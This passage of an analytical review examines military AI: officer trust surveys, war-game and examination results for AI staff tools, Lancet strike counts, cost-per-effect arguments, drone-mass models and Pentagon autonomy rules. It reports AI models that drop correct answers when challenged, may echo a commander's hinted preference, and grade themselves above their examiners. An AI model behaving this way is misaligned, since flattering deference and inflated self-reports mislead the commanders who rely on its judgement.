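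Lushenko concludes that officers are sceptical of working with AI, but his averages suggest a milder view. Fully autonomous systems scored 0.59, or about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, which is on the trusting side of neutral. Systems that shared control with people scored 0.68, or about 3.7. Of the averages he discusses, only that for the highest level of civilian deaths, 0.47, fell below the midpoint. These officers seem willing to trust AI under some conditions, and they care more about what it does to civilians than about how autonomous it is.

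The survey also fits its title badly. Lushenko presents the results as evidence about AI in strategic decisions, but the officers read about Army forces adopting a technology that might be ground-based or airborne and might carry out strikes. Those are questions about battlefield equipment, which is how his article for the Modern War Institute describes the same survey. An officer who trusts a drone to find a tank may still not want software to advise a president on whether to go to war. Lushenko argues that attitudes probably carry over from one level of war to another, but he did not test that in this survey.

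The other survey, Lushenko's *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (2023), did separate tactical from strategic decisions. It compared a baseline group with four others, which read about AI used for each kind of decision under either human or machine oversight. Relative to the baseline, trust fell by 18.8 percent when machines oversaw strategic decisions, the largest drop, and by 10.5 percent when humans did. Officers supported adopting AI for machine-controlled tactical fighting, which Lushenko calls minotaur warfare, more than they trusted it.

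He suggests that officers may feel obliged to accept kinds of warfare they have doubts about. Fear of falling behind could be part of the reason, since officers who thought other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to adopt it too also tended to trust it more. The more detailed survey counts against the idea that rivals' adoption itself builds trust, because randomly varying which countries officers were told had the technology hardly changed their responses. Officers who worry about an arms race may just also be more likely to trust AI.

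Both samples consist of officers who were at two colleges and agreed to take part, so they do not represent the whole force. Age or rank may matter too. Lushenko extended the detailed survey to nearly 500 officer cadets that November. The cadets were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept an inaccurate system if it contributed greatly to the mission.

### When people and machines defer to each other

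The surveys and the war game seem to conflict. In the surveys, officers set careful conditions for trusting AI, but in the war game, one player stood by a plan that he or she had reason to think was wrong. Both can be true, because the surveyed officers knew how precise each system was and how many civilians would die, whereas Donovan's plan looked sound and came with no error rate. One player in one game is weak evidence, but it shows how someone acted under pressure, which Lushenko acknowledges his surveys could not reproduce.

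The war game and the examination together suggest a more worrying problem, which is that a staff using AI can lose the benefit of a second opinion. In the game, the AI gave its answer first and people went along with it. In the examination, the AI changed its answers when people challenged it, sometimes abandoning the right one. The AI's first answer to a commander's open question may therefore fix everyone's thinking, and if the commander hints at the answer he wants, the AI may agree with him.

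An outside record of accuracy would help, and Raven Sentry had the beginnings of one. The models' own assessments are a poor substitute. Gemini gave itself two As and an A-minus, while the faculty gave it two Bs and a B-plus. One officer in Lushenko's survey wanted precision above 95 percent from strike systems that operate without a person to hold accountable. Warnings that are right 70 percent of the time fall far short of that, but they may be accurate enough for deciding where to send a patrol or point a camera.

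Donovan's failures are harder to reconcile with the good marks in the examination. Boyce and colleagues say their findings support those of Wilcox and Metcalf, but Metcalf was one of their examiners, so the two studies are not fully independent. The war games tested planning with an older model, while the examination tested talking about strategy with newer ones. The better result in 2026 could mean that the models had improved or that talking about strategy is easier for them than planning. The college could find out by giving current models the planning tasks from May 2025, having a staff without AI do the same work, and counting the errors in both sets of movement tables.

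## The battlefield record and the case for fielding autonomous weapons faster

### Three ways of acquiring military AI

Donovan's faults went unfixed because its funding covered licences but not development. Ruzic (2026), a defence analyst who consults for European ministries, argues in *Constraint Breeds Lethality* that failures of this kind could lose the United States a war. He expects the West to keep its lead in AI itself. But American weapons programmes typically take five to ten years to go from concept to deployment, and he thinks rivals can adapt theirs in six to 18 months.

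He compares three ways of acquiring military AI. The Western way puts testing, certification and legal review first and produces excellent weapons, but they are few and expensive. Russia sends weapons into battle early and improves them based on the results. When operators complain about range or explosive power, the manufacturer responds within weeks. In exchange for this speed, Russia accepts lower reliability, minimal ethical oversight and dependence on smuggled Western parts.

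Ruzic argues that China combines the strengths of both. In his account, it moves commercial AI into military use through permanent channels, and the state sets technical standards directly. He admits inferring this from public signs, because Chinese institutions are opaque. His evidence includes military exercises and two articles by Wang Ronghui in the Chinese military's newspaper. Wang describes "dissipative warfare", which wears an enemy down by spreading disorder through its military, political and economic systems. Ruzic takes this as a plan to act while Western officials are still reviewing their decisions. The articles show that Chinese military writers are discussing the idea, but they are poor evidence that China buys weapons faster.

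Ruzic treats Ukraine separately, as a wartime system. Fundraisers there meet a unit's needs within days, the government-backed Brave1 programme moves commercial technology to the front within weeks, and developers work close to the troops. He thinks other countries can copy some of these methods but not the threat to national survival that sustains them.

Ruzic's title credits constraint with making weapons more lethal. By constraint he means pressure to deploy quickly and cheaply, and he accepts that simple scarcity can make an army worse. But Russia, unlike the United States, is at war as well as under sanctions, and his own examples suggest that the war matters more. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, funded the Bumblebee, an AI-guided drone that had flown more than 1,000 combat missions in Ukraine by spring 2025. A Russian intelligence report described the components of captured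 Bumblebees as "highest quality." Scarcity cannot explain the Bumblebee, but like Russian drones, it is used in a war where engineers can see what fails. This weakens Ruzic's theory, though it supports his advice to test weapons in combat.

### What the Lancet tracker counts

His main evidence is the Lancet, a Russian loitering munition (a drone that can wait over an area and destroys itself when it strikes a target). He reports about 2,800 recorded strikes through mid-2024, a price of $30,000 to $35,000 per drone, and a Russian-claimed hit rate of 77.7 percent.

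The hit rate comes from LostArmour, a website that tracks Ukrainian losses. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026), in *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, describe the site as pro-Russian. Army Recognition's *Russia Launches Over 2800 Lancet Drones Targeting Ukrainian Artillery*, which Ruzic cites, gives the breakdown as of January 2025:

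| Recorded result | Number | Share of 2,806 |
|---|---|---|
| Target destroyed | 738 | 26.3% |
| Target damaged | 1,444 | 51.5% |
| Result unconfirmed | 417 | 14.9% |
| Remainder, presumably misses | 207 | 7.4% |

Ruzic's date is about six months too early. In the summer of 2024, Military Africa, a defence news site, put LostArmour's total at 2,224.

The larger problem is that the site's count may miss failed launches. According to Military Africa, the site collects online videos of Lancet strikes. Army Recognition calls the 2,806 cases "launches", but a Lancet that Ukrainian troops jammed or shot down may leave no video, and the Russians choose which videos to publish. A hypothetical 1,000 uncounted failures would lower the hit rate to 57 percent.

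Oryx (2022), a site that documents equipment losses from images, kept a separate list until early March 2023. It recorded 113 hits and 41 misses by Lancets and an older munition, the Kub, a hit rate of 73 percent. The similar result is only slightly reassuring, because that list also relies heavily on footage the Russians released, though they also posted misses and strikes on obvious decoys.

The number of hits also exceeds the number of targets. Isegoria's *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025), a blog post quoting a report on the drone, notes that many LostArmour videos show repeated strikes on one target until it is destroyed. A target may survive even repeated strikes, because the warhead weighs only three to five kilograms. In RUSI's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, a Ukrainian officer says he has seen his gun "destroyed" several times online, though it still works.

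The totals also do not show how well autonomous weapons perform. Typically, a scout drone finds the target, and its operator watches the strike and orders another if the first fails. Some Lancets guide themselves in the last part of the flight, and Ruzic writes that Russian software selects targets "without meaningful human review". But the totals do not separate those strikes from ones in which a person chose the target, so they are better evidence for cheap guided weapons than for autonomous ones.

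### The price of a destroyed target

Ruzic wants the Pentagon to judge AI weapons by cost per effect, the total cost of a programme divided by its confirmed results in battle. He compares a loitering munition with the MQ-9 Reaper, a large reusable American drone used for surveillance and strikes. A $30 million Reaper that destroys 100 targets costs $300,000 per target, ten times as much as a $30,000 munition that destroys one target.

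This example assumes that the munition never misses. At the claimed hit rate, a Lancet costs about $38,600 to $45,000 per hit. If only destroyed targets count, as in the Reaper's case, the cost rises to between $114,000 and $133,000 per target. The Lancet is still cheaper, but only by a factor of two or three.

The Reaper's figure is even less certain, because Ruzic chose 100 targets for illustration. A Reaper that destroyed 300 targets would cost $100,000 per target, less than the Lancet, while one shot down after destroying ten would cost $3 million. According to RUSI's *Clear Warning*, the United States had reportedly lost 24 Reapers in its war with Iran by 10 April 2026, six weeks after the fighting began. At Ruzic's price, that is at least $720 million. These losses are better evidence for his worry about expensive aircraft than his cost-per-target calculation is.

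The comparison also uses purchase prices instead of the total programme costs that his own definition requires. A Reaper needs a crew, maintenance and a missile or bomb for each strike. A Lancet needs a crew and usually a scout drone, which can be the weak point. In 2024 Ukraine began using small interceptor drones to bring down the scouts. Kulakova's *Ukraine's FPV Drones Slash Russian Lancet Attacks, Reducing Strikes by 90%* reports that recorded Lancet strikes fell from 180 in August to 24 in the first part of November. Some of that fall may reflect missing video, because the scouts also film the strikes. Recorded use later recovered to some extent. Defense Mirror's *Lancet Loitering Munitions Linked to More Than 4,000 Uses in Ukraine Conflict* (2025) implies about 120 recorded uses a month between January and November 2025, if its total is comparable with LostArmour's. The 2024 average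 was about 150.

Cost per effect also depends on which effects are counted. Ruzic calls the Reaper's surveillance "unmatched", but his example gives it no value. The measure can also undervalue the Lancet. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans describe Ukrainian gunners leaving their guns after firing, building shelters and covering them with nets. Crews do not fire while they are hiding, but a count of destroyed targets leaves out that effect.

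They also found that Russian forces fired somewhat less artillery in weeks when they used more Lancets, with correlations of about −0.3 in three sectors of the front. This is consistent with Lancets replacing shells, but their test of whether Lancet use rose before artillery fire fell was not statistically significant, and they call the weapon's effect modest. Russia has struggled to turn its precision strikes into breakthroughs, so a low price per target has not been enough to win battles of manoeuvre.

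The measure would be more useful for comparing weapons that do the same job. An army could test two loitering munitions against the same kind of howitzer under the same jamming and count the cost of scouts and crews for both.

### Five reforms

Ruzic makes five recommendations, which he says need no new law or larger budget:

1. Test AI weapons in combat with Ukraine and future allies at war. American representatives would observe, and ethics boards would decide within 72 hours.
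2. Make cost per effect a primary measure in buying AI weapons.
3. Turn temporary fast-track programmes into permanent ones, with development cycles of 12 months at most.
4. Reserve 1 to 2 percent of major programme budgets for research on problems that combat tests reveal.
5. Pay contractors for confirmed results in battle instead of for meeting specifications.

The first reform supplies the data for the second and fifth, so accurate counting matters. A company that earns money for each destroyed howitzer has a reason to count a damaged one as destroyed. The Pentagon would need someone without a stake in the contract to check the footage and, where possible, the wreck.

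Ruzic's third reform would require a weapon to be proven on the battlefield before the Pentagon expanded production. If no ally were at war, that rule could hold up the programmes he wants to accelerate. It would have to allow realistic exercises as a substitute, with an opposing team free to jam and deceive.

### Drones in large numbers

In the Winter 2025–26 issue of Parameters, Erik Davis argues that cheap drones produce a "mass effect" that challenges the traditional principle of concentrating forces. He uses two mathematical models of combat to help explain why numbers matter so much.

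Lanchester's square law applies when every weapon on each side can aim at the enemy. A force's strength is then proportional to the quality of its weapons multiplied by the square of their number. A force with twice as many weapons can match an enemy whose weapons are each four times as effective.

Hughes's salvo equations, which come from naval warfare, subtract the shots a defence stops from those that would otherwise hit. If a base can stop 20 drones, five get through when 25 arrive and 30 get through when 50 arrive, so doubling the attack multiplies the damage by six.

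Davis also uses Jevons' paradox, in which people often use more of a resource when they can use it more efficiently, and the Red Queen effect, in which rivals must keep adapting just to stay level. He expects the production of cheap precision weapons to accelerate. The war with Iran fits the salvo model. *Clear Warning* reports that stopping an Iranian Shahed-136 loitering munition cost roughly 28 times as much as the munition. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost about $1,000 each, which suggests that this ratio can change quickly.

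The square law fits the Lancet less well, because extra munitions help little without scouts to find targets. Geography matters too, and Small Wars Journal (2026) warns against applying Ukraine's lessons everywhere. It notes that the US Marine Corps chose two loitering munitions that cost much more than ordinary quadcopters. In Forces News' *Stop the over-reliance on drones to win future battles*, RUSI advises Western forces not to depend on drones as heavily as Ukraine does.

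In the Spring 2026 issue of Parameters, Michael Carvelli addresses a narrower problem, how to breach minefields. He argues that the Army needs minefield-breaching munitions to succeed in large-scale combat, and he would build them by combining existing technologies. The 2023 Ukrainian counteroffensive shows the need for them. According to Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, Russian forces often struck vehicles that mines had already immobilised. A munition that clears mines also raises fewer moral problems than one that targets people. But vehicles in the cleared lane would still face Lancets, helicopters and artillery.

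Zachary Kallenborn's 2022 article *InfoSwarms* connects drone swarms with information warfare. Drones in a swarm coordinate by exchanging data, so an enemy can attack the data links instead of shooting down each drone. The International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS 2026) reports that Ukrainian officials consider autonomous swarms unlikely soon, although some Russian drones reportedly carry modems that could let them communicate with one another. Large numbers of drones are already a problem for defenders, even when the drones can't communicate with one another.

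### What the rules require

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, permits them and does not require a person to approve every shot. According to Deveraux, the 2023 text requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in approving development. Tests must show that a weapon works against an enemy who adapts, and the people responsible must be able to understand and audit it.

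A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it has to get new instructions from an operator or, in Deveraux's account, destroy itself or return to base. He points out that this burdens units whose communications are jammed, though those units may have the most use for an autonomous weapon.

Ruzic lists human-in-the-loop controls among the things that slow Western forces down. The Pentagon's directive requires human judgement but not a human in the loop, so the Pentagon could speed up testing and approval without weakening that requirement.

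Commanders would still not know exactly what that rule requires. Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short document. To address this, he would have the Army certify operators. A division or joint task force might control weapons that fly deep into enemy territory, while a brigade or battalion could release less controversial ones. The department could forbid attacks on people, or on wheeled vehicles that look civilian. Before each mission, staff would complete a checklist covering flight paths, target areas and how long the weapon may operate without contact. Units would report mistakes to a shared database, as they do with aviation accidents.

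Suppose a battalion wants to send such a weapon after howitzers beyond a village. Under Deveraux's scheme, a certified operator would keep the flight path away from the houses and set a time limit, and the commander would answer for the decision. But if a bus full of civilians stopped beside a gun after launch, the checklist could not make the weapon wait. Deveraux quotes Robert Sparrow's warning that telling combatants from civilians is not the same as recognising a legitimate target. Setting short time limits and using the weapons only where civilians are unlikely to appear would reduce this danger.

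### Speed and escalation

Ruzic treats slow procurement and slow decisions to fire as parts of one problem, but an army can speed up procurement without speeding up decisions to fire. Russian engineers can improve a Lancet within weeks while an operator still watches every strike. A human usually has time to check a target, such as a howitzer in a tree line, except in split-second defence.

That time can matter beyond the battlefield. On 5 March 2026, Iranian loitering munitions struck an airport in Azerbaijan, which *Clear Warning* says widened the war politically and geographically. Nothing indicates that a machine chose that target. But an autonomous weapon that crossed a border by mistake could have a similar effect, and the government that launched it would have to persuade its neighbour that nobody had ordered the attack. Deveraux suggests restricting autonomous weapons where an unintended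 strike could have strategic consequences.

The danger would be greater in a war between Russia and NATO. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans explain that the fighting in Ukraine is a "local war" by Russian definitions. In Russian thinking, limited use of nuclear weapons is probable in a "regional war", which involves several states. If cheap autonomous weapons destroyed Russia's air-defence radars within hours, their cost per effect would be very low, but Moscow might see the loss as preparation for a much larger attack.

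Ruzic mentions strategic stability once, as an aim of Western rules on AI, and does not weigh it against speed. His plan to send American representatives to observe weapons in combat carries a similar risk. If a Russian strike killed some of them, the United States would have to decide how to respond to the deaths of its officials in a war it was only observing.
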